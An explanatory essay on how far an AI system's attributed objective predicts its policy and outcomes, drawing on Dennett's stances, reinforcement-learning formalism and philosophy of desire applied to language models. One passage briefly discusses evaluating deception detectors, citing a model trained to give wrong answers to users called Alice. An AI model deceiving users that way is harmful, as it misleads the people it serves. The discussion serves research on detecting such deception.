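# Predicting what an AI system will bring about from its attributed objective and its policy

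## Objectives, policies and outcomes

People often describe an AI system by what it is trying to achieve. They say that a chess program is trying to win, a video recommender is trying to keep its users watching, or a coding assistant is trying to get the tests to pass. Such a description is called an attributed objective, because an observer attributes it to the system to explain what the system has done and predict what it will do next. The observer may state it in everyday words, as a "goal", or as a mathematical function that scores how well things have gone. Whether the objective also predicts what the system will bring about, that is, the state the world ends up in, depends on how the system acts in each situation it may meet and on how the rest of the world responds. Most of the ideas for studying these links come from the philosophy of mind, where Daniel Dennett asked in the 1970s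 when it is useful to credit a machine with beliefs and desires, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

### A mouse and a piece of cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) uses an example small enough to work out by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

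A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, here the positions of the mouse and the cheese. An *action* is one of the options open to the system, here a move to the left or to the right. The *environment* is everything outside the system that determines which state follows from an action, including chance and other agents. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) counts as environment anything that the system cannot change arbitrarily, even a robot's motors or an animal's muscles and skeleton. If the mouse decides to go left and its leg gives way, that failure is part of the environment.

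The *policy* is the rule that gives the system's probability of each action for every input. Suppose the mouse heads towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its policy then has two rows: with the cheese on the left, it goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and with the cheese on the right, the probabilities swap. Both rows belong to the policy even if the cheese has always been on the right so far. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make the same point about systems in general: a theorist who has the policy knows how the system would behave under any number of input sequences, whereas an ordinary observer has a sample, which is the *observed behaviour*.

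The same vocabulary can be stretched to cover language models that work as agents. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) treat the policy as corresponding to the model's internal parameters. The policy's input is the whole history of the interaction so far. Its actions are mostly tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces in sequence, and some of these call external tools. The environment returns things such as web pages or the results of running code.

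The description so far leaves out the mouse's objective, which an observer needs numbers to write down. A *utility function* assigns a number to each whole outcome or history. In the version MacDermott and colleagues use, getting the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the system's objective is then to maximise the expected sum of those numbers, often with later rewards counting for less.

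The two formats are closely related, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how. It starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. Suppose the preferences cover every pair of gambles, never run in a circle, do not flip when the same alternative is mixed into both sides, and always allow some mixture of a better and a worse option to be exactly as good as an option ranked between them. Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. The function is unique up to its zero point and a positive change of scale, so scoring the cheese +10 and its absence 0 expresses the same objective as +1 and −1. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history, and it may depend on everything that has happened before. To make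 the reward depend on the latest step alone, the paper adds a further condition, which fixes how much a preference between two histories may shrink when the same step comes before both.

"Reward" can also mean the signal that designers send a system during training, which they choose to get the behaviour they want. This double meaning causes a good deal of confusion. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. The attributed objective is an observer's hypothesis about the trained system, and it need not match the signal that was used to train it.

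### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considered a person who plays against a chess computer and wants to predict its moves. The player could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of nature to calculate how the machine's physical state and each input lead to a move. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice for a computer, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it is not plugged in. The player could also take the *design stance*, which means ignoring the hardware, assuming that every part works as designed, and following the program. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction no longer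 holds if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from their design or physical state. The player's remaining option is to take the *intentional stance*, which means working out the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expecting the machine to make it.

Dennett's later paper sets out a procedure for making such predictions. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. As a rule of thumb, the predictor attributes to the system a belief in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it; a false belief needs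 a special explanation of how it arose. The predictor then attributes basic desires, such as survival, food and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. The predictor assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational and revises this downward as the evidence requires.

The 1971 paper also uses a mouse as an example. The mouse can see a cat waiting at the left mousehole and cheese at the right one. An observer attributes these two beliefs to the mouse, along with the desires to eat and to avoid the cat, and predicts that it will go right. The observer can do this without knowing anything about the mouse's brain or its history in mazes.

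By Dennett's own account, the recipe yields a decision in many instances but not in all. A typical chess position has very many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so the stance narrows the options sharply but often not to a single move. Likewise, it cannot predict the exact trades a stockbroker will make today, though it may support great confidence that the broker will not buy utilities. The earlier paper lists the ways such predictions go wrong, each of which can leave a gap between knowing an objective and knowing a policy. The observer may misjudge the system's information or goals, or may be worse than the system at finding the best move. The goals may not single out one best move, and the system may have a design flaw that no assumption of rationality could reveal.

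Using the stance commits nobody to a view about what goes on inside the machine. In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic: one person can treat the same computer intentionally as its opponent, from the design stance as its programmer and from the physical stance as its repairer. (In *True Believers* Dennett goes further: being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires, and whether a system is so predictable is an objective fact. Dennett presents this as a mild realism that keeps something of interpretationism, the view that such attributions are a matter of interpretation. The method of prediction does not depend on it.)

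### The probability of an outcome

To get from a policy to an outcome, one follows the paths that the policy and the environment can produce together. A path is a sequence of states and actions: a starting state, an action, the state that follows, another action, and so on. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, gives the standard formula for its probability. Written out for two steps, it is

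P(path) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁)

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability that the world starts in state s₀. The terms in π are the policy's: the probability that the system takes action a in state s. The remaining terms belong to the environment, and give the probability of each next state once the system has acted. An outcome may be reachable by several paths, so its probability is a sum:

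P(outcome) = Σ P(path), taken over all paths that end in that outcome

Suppose the mouse starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with the cheese at one end, and makes two moves. It still heads towards the cheese with probability 0.8 each time. It reaches the cheese only if it moves towards it twice, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It returns to the middle if it moves towards the cheese and then away, or away and then towards. Each of these paths has probability 0.16, for a total of 0.32. The mouse ends up at the wrong end with the remaining probability of 0.04. These numbers are the same whichever end holds the cheese, so the starting probabilities make no difference here.

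If the floor is slippery, so that one move in ten carries the mouse the opposite way, the same policy produces different results. The chance of a step towards the cheese drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the chance of reaching it in two moves drops to about 0.55.

The formula assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. Bowling and colleagues drop that assumption and let each action and observation depend on everything that came before, which suits a language model working from a long transcript. The formula is still a product, with one factor from the environment and one from the policy at each step.

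### Where the objective drops out

No term in these formulas refers to an objective. The starting state, the environment and the whole policy together determine the probability of every outcome, so an observer who knows all three would not change any of these probabilities on learning what the system is trying to achieve. OpenAI's presentation uses reward only afterwards, to calculate how well the policy does on average by weighting the reward along each path by that path's probability.

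The mouse on the dry floor shows that the redundancy is complete. With +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse's expected utility is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. An observer could reverse the signs and say that the mouse is trying to avoid the cheese but does so poorly. Its expected utility would then be −0.28, but it would still reach the cheese with probability 0.64.

The formula also covers systems that receive rewards while they run and systems that keep learning. Li and colleagues, for instance, include past rewards in the history on which the agent's next action depends. Such a reward is an input like any other. The environment produces it, the policy gives the response, and the formula already contains both. A system that keeps learning is a harder case because its action probabilities tomorrow depend on what happens to it today. A snapshot of how it acts now will not predict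 them, so an observer who has only the snapshot does need to know which rewards will shape the system. But the full policy, which gives the next action for every possible history, would include the effects of the learning.

The objective can be redundant for prediction even if some internal state works as a goal and steers what the system does. The policy's probabilities already include that state's effects, so counting it again would add nothing.

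Dennett makes a similar point about a lectern. We could describe it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. The description is useless for prediction, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Likewise, an observer who has a system's complete policy already knows what the system will do, so attributing an objective to it does not improve the prediction. Dennett argues that such an observer would still need beliefs and desires, since they pick out patterns that a purely physical forecast misses, but this claim is about understanding the system and does not change the forecast.

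### Filling in the unobserved part

In practice, nobody has the complete policy of an interesting system. The mouse's policy is a table with two rows, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens, and real inputs run to many thousands of tokens. A developer who has the model's parameters can compute its response to any of these inputs, but can try only a tiny fraction of them. Outsiders have only some transcripts, some test results and perhaps a description of the training.

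An attributed objective is useful for guessing the missing rows of a policy. Suppose an observer has watched the mouse only on days when the cheese was on the right, and has seen it go right most of the time. These observations fit both a mouse that is after the cheese and one that merely tends to go right, but only the first would mostly go left in the missing row, where the cheese is on the left.

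The same holds for attributions that matter much more. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that whether a system deserves the label "strategically deceptive" depends on how it would behave in other scenarios. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One test is to see whether it still whines when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting out of habit. Similarly, a language model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is more likely carrying out a trained response than trying to make Alice believe anything.

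An objective is also more useful than a list of past actions for predicting behavior in new situations. If the mouse is in a maze it has never seen, the old two-row table has no entries for the new junctions, but "it is after the cheese" still yields a prediction at each of them. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in a passage that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That is a good reason to look for objectives, but the one an observer has settled on may still be wrong, and a wrong objective yields predictions in new situations just as easily.

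Predicting an outcome from an objective therefore takes more than one inference, and each needs a premise that the objective does not supply. To infer the policy from the objective, an observer has to assume something about what the system believes and how competently it acts on those beliefs. Predicting the outcome from the policy requires premises about the environment, such as whether the floor is slippery, what other agents will do and how chance events will turn out. Somebody usually has to infer the objective from behaviour first, which engineers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. More than one objective can fit, even if the observer knows the entire policy.

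## How philosophers connect desire with action

An observer who expects a mouse to turn left because it wants the cheese is reasoning the way people reason about one another every day. Philosophers have long argued about why such reasoning works. They usually call the objective a "desire", a term they apply to duties and whims as well as cravings, and they disagree about what a desire is. The disagreement matters for prediction because each theory supports a different expectation about a creature that has a desire.

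### A traveller and two Londons

Much of the modern debate starts from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson holds that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together a *primary reason*. A person can have the attitude without judging that the action is worth doing. For example, a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, and one day give in to it, without ever thinking it a good idea.

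An example from a later essay in the book shows why predicting an action requires knowing both a desire and a belief. A man at an airport wants to board a plane to London, England. We can't predict which way he will walk from that desire alone. He might go to any of the gates, or go home if he thinks the last flight has left. If we also know that he believes the plane marked "London" is going to London, England, we can predict that he will board it, as long as he is able to and does not want something else more.

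In Davidson's story, a man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane he believes is going there, but it is bound for London, Ontario. An observer who knew his desire and belief could correctly predict that he would board, but would also need to know the plane's real destination to predict where he would end up. Even if his belief had been true, the plane might have turned back with engine trouble. So a desire and a belief can be enough to predict what someone does, but getting the result they want also depends on whether every belief the plan relies on is true and whether the action succeeds.

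Actions also have results that nobody wanted. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts all this as one action under four descriptions. The wish to turn on the light explains why the person flipped the switch but not why they alerted the prowler, and an observer who knew only of the wish would have had no reason to expect that result.

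Someone can have a reason for an action but perform it for a different reason. Davidson imagines a poisoner who wants to spare Charles pain, also wants him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning. For Davidson, the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action. Many philosophers in 1963 thought that reasons could not cause anything, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, gives Davidson most of the credit for changing their minds. The distinction also helps with prediction. If a doctor arrived with a good painkiller, a poisoner acting out of pity would put the poison away, but one acting to get rid of Charles would not.

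### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act. In its usual form, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, says this characterises desire by its role alongside belief, not by any particular feeling. The reference to belief excludes tics, since without it a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

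Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version as their model of the view. For Stalnaker, to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if one's beliefs were true. The traveller fits this definition because, if the plane marked "London" did fly to England, as he believes, boarding it would tend to get him there. The definition leaves open where boarding it will actually take him.

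Stalnaker's matching definition of belief is that people believe P if they are ready to do things that would generally get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Since each definition relies on the other, an observer cannot work out a person's desires first and the beliefs afterwards. A man who boards the plane to Ontario may want to go there, or he may want to go to England and wrongly believe that the plane is going there. An observer would need to see more of his behaviour to tell which, such as what he does when the pilot announces the destination.

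Frank Ramsey had already seen in 1927 that this link could explain what beliefs are about. His example was a chicken that has learned to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and a true one if they are. In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed the idea into a general theory called *success semantics*. On this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that, when the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action fulfils that desire. What the traveller believes about the plane is whatever would have to be true for boarding it to get him what he wants, whether that is a meeting in Westminster or a view of the Thames.

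The obvious objection is that a traveller could be right about the destination and still not arrive because of engine trouble. Whyte replies that the agent also believes there are no obstacles, so a failed action always involves some false belief. Critics doubt that anyone has beliefs about every possible obstacle. The theory also needs an independent account of when a desire is fulfilled, or it would explain belief and desire in terms of each other. Whyte later proposed looking at what normally satisfies the desire and reinforces the behaviour it caused. Even if these replies work, an observer can use the theory to predict success only after checking that all the relevant beliefs are true, which takes knowledge of the environment.

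Some objections to the dispositional view concern what counts as a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and who becomes so nervous that he serves in just that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, but he does not want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this result by defining desires as states whose *function* is to produce actions that satisfy them, just as the heart's function is to pump blood. No part of the player has the function of making him serve badly. Other desires, such as the desire never to have been born, seem to have no connection with action. Defenders of the dispositional view may call these wishes, but they still give an observer very little to predict.

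### Pleasure, goodness, attention and learning

Someone who wants tea tends to make some, but usually also enjoys the thought of it, considers it a good idea, and keeps thinking about it. Rival theories of desire start from these other features rather than from the tendency to act.

On the pleasure-based theory, to desire that something be the case is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. An observer who knows what someone desires can therefore predict their feelings. Galen Strawson argues that there could be creatures with such feelings and no disposition to act. If so, an observer who knew everything they desired could infer nothing from it about what they would do. Their pleasure would also be an unreliable sign that they had got what they desired, since a convincing false report would please them too.

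Other philosophers hold that to desire something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good. This view predicts what a person will praise or recommend, but it predicts action only if people pursue what they find good, which they do not always do. David Lewis showed that assuming a rational person is motivated to bring something about exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good leads to inconsistencies in standard decision theory, because the theory has different rules for revising beliefs and desires. Several philosophers have since offered reformulations meant to avoid this result. A simpler problem is that rats seem to want to get away from cats, though they probably have no notion of goodness.

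T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in having one's attention drawn insistently to reasons in favour of something. An observer could use this to predict what a person will notice. Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the largely unconscious process that strengthens some habits and weakens others. An observer could use his theory to predict how a creature will change. On this theory, desires commonly affect action and feeling but need not, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have them. An observer applying the theory to an artificial system would look for whatever drives the system's learning, which need not match the objective that best predicts the trained system's behaviour.

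### Whole patterns and inner states

Many philosophers say that a creature has a desire if it shows enough of these features, rather than singling out one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this group in two. Functionalists, among whom it places Lewis, take a desire to be an internal state that plays enough of the causal roles people ordinarily associate with desire. Interpretationists such as Davidson take a desire to be a state of the whole organism, which has the desire if that is the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole. Nothing further inside the organism has to correspond to the desire. Dennett, who thinks reliable predictability is enough, is also an interpretationist.

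Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a mental state needs an internal representation with the right role in the system's workings.

The difference affects how an observer should respond when a prediction fails. An interpretationist may put one failure down to a slip or a false belief, but if the predictions keep failing, they must conclude that the attribution was wrong, because only successful interpretation supported it. A representationalist could say that the desire is there but something is preventing it from affecting behaviour, which makes the attribution harder to refute from behaviour alone. But representationalism also offers evidence that interpretationists have less use for, since someone who can inspect the system might find the desire before it has affected what the system does.

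### Weak will, rival desires and a climber

Davidson has gone to bed after a hard day without brushing his teeth. His teeth are strong, decay is slow at his age, and getting up might ruin his sleep, so he concludes that, all things considered, he would do better to stay where he is. Then he gets up and brushes them. Philosophers call this *weakness of will*, or incontinence: intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. (Most examples have pleasure defeating duty, and Davidson chose one that goes the other way to show that the problem is not a moral one.)

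Three plausible claims seem to conflict. People who want to do x more than y, and believe they are free to do either, will do x if they intentionally do either one. People who judge that x would be better than y want to do x more. And people sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse. Davidson keeps all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. "All things considered, staying in bed is better" is a judgement about what a set of reasons supports, much as "a falling barometer makes rain likely" is about what a piece of evidence supports. "Staying in bed is better" is an unconditional judgement, and Davidson thinks intentional actions match judgements of this second kind. A person can accept that the reasons taken together favour staying in bed and still fail to draw the unconditional conclusion.

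This may remove the contradiction, but it does not help predict what Davidson will do. Someone who knew all his reasons and how he had weighed them would have expected him to stay in bed, and so would someone who thought that desiring a thing is believing it good. A defender of the dispositional view can say that he must have wanted to brush his teeth more, but the evidence for this is that he got up. Davidson's own explanation is that the causally strongest reason need not be the one the agent thinks best.

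Conflicting desires make action hard to predict even when nobody is weak-willed. One desire is usually defined as stronger than another if the agent would act on it when the two conflict, all else being equal and a different action being able to satisfy each. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may do more for a child they love when wide awake than when sleepy, or when the benefit is immediate rather than a month away, though they seem to care just as much. An observer who judged a parent's concern by what the parent did when sleepy would underestimate what the parent would do when wide awake. An observer who assumed the concern was constant would need to know how tiredness affects what the parent does about it.

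In Davidson's most famous example, the desired result comes about in the wrong way. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief together caused the movement, and the movement had the result he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

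Another case, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, goes wrong at a later stage. A gunman misses his target by a wide margin, but the noise sets off a stampede of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman planned to kill the victim with the bullet, not by causing a stampede, so this requirement may deal with his case. Davidson thought it could not deal with the climber, where the trouble arises between the desire and the movement. If we add that the desire and belief must first cause a further desire to loosen his grip, we still have to explain how that further desire caused the movement. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right route.

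In both cases the outcome matches the desire, but the match is not evidence of how the person will behave in other situations. Suppose a clamp had held the rope, and opening it took two deliberate movements. A climber who had decided to drop his companion would have opened it, but one whose hands were only trembling would probably have left it shut. The two climbers have different policies, even though they act alike on the one occasion we have seen. Stalnaker's definition gives the right result here if we read "disposed" strictly, because loosening his grip once does not show that a climber is ready to do whatever would get rid of the weight. But the definition leaves open what kind of internal process that readiness has to involve.

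### Can "other things equal" be tested?

All these difficulties tempt people to say that someone who wants tea will make tea, *other things being equal*. The dispute over Davidson's theory came to include whether such a statement is testable. Murray recounts that philosophers commonly objected to treating reasons as causes on the grounds that causes and effects were supposed to fall under laws, and no laws connect reasons with actions.

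Paul Churchland tried to state such a law. In Davidson's simplified version, people will perform an action if they want some result, believe that the action is a way to get it and that there is no better way, have no overriding want, and know how to perform the action and are able to. This looks much more precise than "other things being equal", but Davidson objected that we may be able to tell that a want was overriding only from the fact that it overrode the others. If the person fails to act, a defender of the law can always say that some stronger want was at work, so nothing could count against the law. Davidson also argued that the law could be false even when all its conditions are met. A person might have the desire and the belief but not put them together, just as people often fail to notice what follows from their beliefs.

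Davidson still thought that reasons can explain actions. Someone who watches a rock break a window can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. The generalisation "Fragile things tend to break when struck hard enough" is evidence that such a law exists, but refining it would not produce the law, which would be quantitative and use quite different concepts. Davidson thought the same of our generalisations about desire. A strict law of behaviour would probably have to be stated in physical terms, and then it would no longer be about what people want.

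Defenders of more modest generalisations can reply that we can estimate the strength of a want without relying on the action we are trying to predict. Decision theorists estimate strengths from a person's choices between many pairs of options, and can use the estimates to predict new choices. These predictions sometimes fail. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, each worth about four dollars on average, but with different largest wins and losses. Many people chose one bet but bid more for the other. No single ranking of the bets accounts for both answers, so a ranking estimated from the choices would have predicted the wrong bids.

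A failed prediction of this kind gives some reassurance that claims about desire can be tested. The test works because the experimenters fix how strong the relevant desires are before they look at the behaviour. If observers can add a stronger rival desire whenever a prediction fails, they can no longer test their claims or learn from their mistakes.

### Do language models have desires?

Philosophers have begun to apply these theories to language models. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if humans produced text like a chatbot's, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed that their words expressed such responses. Philosophers disagree about whether the same assumption is right for a model.

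Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions. They argue that a system that does these things must have knowledge, beliefs and intentions, because answering requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this method with the more usual one of taking a theory of mind and checking whether models satisfy it. The argument depends largely on whether "answer" means the same thing for a model as it does for a person. A sceptic will say that the model produces text that looks like an answer, and that using the word assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

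Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss, point out that a model can make up a new name for a new thing. No earlier human text explains what that name refers to, so it seems to refer because the model intended it to. In this respect a model seems unlike a library, whose books have meaning only because people wrote them. For anyone with some confidence in interpretationism, such names are evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

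Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. They also hold that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, but they think it implausible that a model has such intentions, so they conclude that its outputs have no literal meaning. The two sides agree on much of the connection between meaning and intention, but disagree about whether it is more obvious that the outputs mean something or that the model intends nothing. Seeing more fluent text is unlikely to change either side's mind.

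Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument concerns language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory, records its observations in a log, and uses the model to plan each day and revise the plan as needed. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other resident, invited them, asked which activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is the sort of behaviour Stalnaker's definition requires, and that an interpreter would struggle to explain those conversations without mentioning the party. They conclude that on dispositional and interpretationist theories, language agents have beliefs and desires.

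These theories set quite a low standard, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recognise. On Stalnaker's theory, even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Some versions of interpretationism might have to attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers. Dennett excludes thermometers by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The pleasure-based theory sets a much higher standard, because it implies that artificial systems cannot have desires if they cannot have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that duty could move someone to act without any pleasure, and that most theories do not make desire depend on consciousness.

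The Smallville agent is an unusually easy case for prediction because its goal is written in its files in plain English. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count this as part of the appeal of such agents, which they argue behave predictably by the laws of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining action by beliefs and desires. If Davidson was right, these laws can only be rough. An observer who read the file would expect the agent to invite people to the party, but whether anyone came would still depend on the other residents.

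Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, taking the evidence that language models represent the world to be strong but leaving open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require. One piece of evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an earlier ChatGPT model made more generous offers after playing the responder, while GPT-4's offers did not change. Goldstein and Levinstein think that results like these suggest the models can reason about other players. The results could also indicate unstable aims, since having played the other role does not change the payoffs in the next game.

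Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more impressive, because they break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. They give three reasons to hesitate over the natural description of such an agent as wanting to satisfy the user's request. The user sets the goal, a session typically starts without any memory of earlier ones, and training, system instructions and user requests may leave the agent with a patchwork of tendencies and no clear ranking among them. The first reason seems weak to me, since an employee can want to finish a job that someone else assigned. Memory depends on how an agent is designed, and the Smallville agents already carried theirs from one day to the next. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because when tendencies conflict, an observer who does not know which will win cannot predict what the agent will do.

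The objection they take most seriously is that slightly different wording can produce very different behaviour. They consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, so that the agent in a chess session wants to win and the agent in a poetry session has no interest in chess. This leaves open which entity would have the desire. The second is that a single desire, such as the desire to please the user, might explain all the variation, and a model that contradicts itself is saying things it does not believe.

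Both replies make desires easier to attribute to a model but less useful for predicting what it will do. If every conversation has its own desires, what an observer learns from one may not carry over to the next. A desire to please the user does carry over, but we can predict very little from it until we know what the model takes the user to want. An observer who infers that afterwards, from the model's behavior, can make the desire fit almost any reply. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing how well a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt. They also expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a language model, which they can't do with a person.

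## What behaviour an objective predicts

Even if an observer has found the right objective and can write it down as a utility function, predicting that the system will do whatever serves that objective best can leave much of its behaviour open. Several ways of acting may serve the objective equally well, and few systems always find the best one.

### Six routes to one corner

An *optimal policy* is one that achieves the highest expected utility available. To find such policies, we calculate the highest expected utility achievable after each action in each state, then mark the action or actions with the highest value in that state. According to *3.8 Optimal Value Functions*, a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook, any policy that gives probability only to the marked actions is optimal. If a state has two marked actions, an optimal policy may always take the same one or choose between them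 at random.

Suppose the mouse starts in the top left corner of an open 3-by-3 grid, the cheese is in the bottom right, and the objective is to reach the cheese in as few moves as possible. The mouse needs two moves right and two moves down, in any order, so there are six shortest routes. An observer who knows the objective can predict that the mouse will be at the cheese after four moves, but not which of the six routes it will take.

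Even the probability that the mouse crosses the centre depends on how it breaks ties. Four of the six routes pass through the centre, so a mouse that picks a route at random will cross it two times in three. A mouse that tosses a fair coin wherever two moves are equally good will cross it only half the time, because each of the two routes round the edge takes two coin tosses and so has a probability of 1/4. A mouse that keeps to the wall will never cross it, though all three mice are optimal. In software, the order in which a program checks the actions may break the tie, if the program switches to a later action only when it is strictly better.

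If we replace that piece of cheese with one in each of the other two corners, both two moves from the start, and end the trial when the mouse reaches either, the objective no longer determines even the final cell. It rules out the other seven cells, but an optimal policy can end at the upper piece with any probability from 0 to 1.

The words "in as few moves as possible" also matter, because if the mouse only had to reach the cheese eventually, a policy of wandering for an hour first would be optimal too. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies, and adds that these typically visit different states or take different actions.

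### Sure of the win, unsure of the move

Chess players know what their opponent is trying to achieve and still can't predict the next move, but they may be very sure of the result, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He gives the example of a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district. This confidence requires knowing that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, knows the city and can plan a route.

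A reader of the post objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without knowing its path, even though gravity isn't intelligent. But a ball that lodges behind a peg stays there, whereas a driver who finds a road closed takes another. A second reader compared the driver to a thermostat, which turns on the heating in response to changes in the weather and in the number of people in the room. Those changes are hard to predict, so it's hard to predict when the heating will come on, but responding to them keeps the room at a predictable temperature.

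In a companion post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines assigning a probability to each move that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, might make in any position. A computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky would make the same forecast of the next move against either opponent, but he would expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov.

This is consistent with the rule that a policy and an environment together determine the probability of every outcome, because Yudkowsky's probabilities are the computer's actual policy but only guesses about Kasparov's. Suppose a game comes down to ten choices between two moves, one that keeps the win and one that throws it away, and an amateur who can't tell them apart gives each a probability of 50%. A computer that tosses a coin will choose correctly all ten times in one game out of 1,024 on average,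 while a champion who always sees the winning move will do so in every game. The amateur can predict that the champion will play the winning move, but not that it will be knight to f5. Predicting a win this way depends on a gap in skill. If Kasparov plays someone equally strong, we learn very little about who will win from knowing that both want to.

Computers can now predict human chess moves better than an amateur could, though far from perfectly. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Maia-3 on records of fast online games, giving it the recent positions and both players' ratings. On a test set of 884,049 positions, it picked the move the player made 57.1% of the time, a new record. Someone reasoning only from the aim of winning, without such records, could hardly expect to do better. The researchers also trained models to copy a chess engine,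 and one reason they give for why even these could not reach 100% is that some positions have several best moves.

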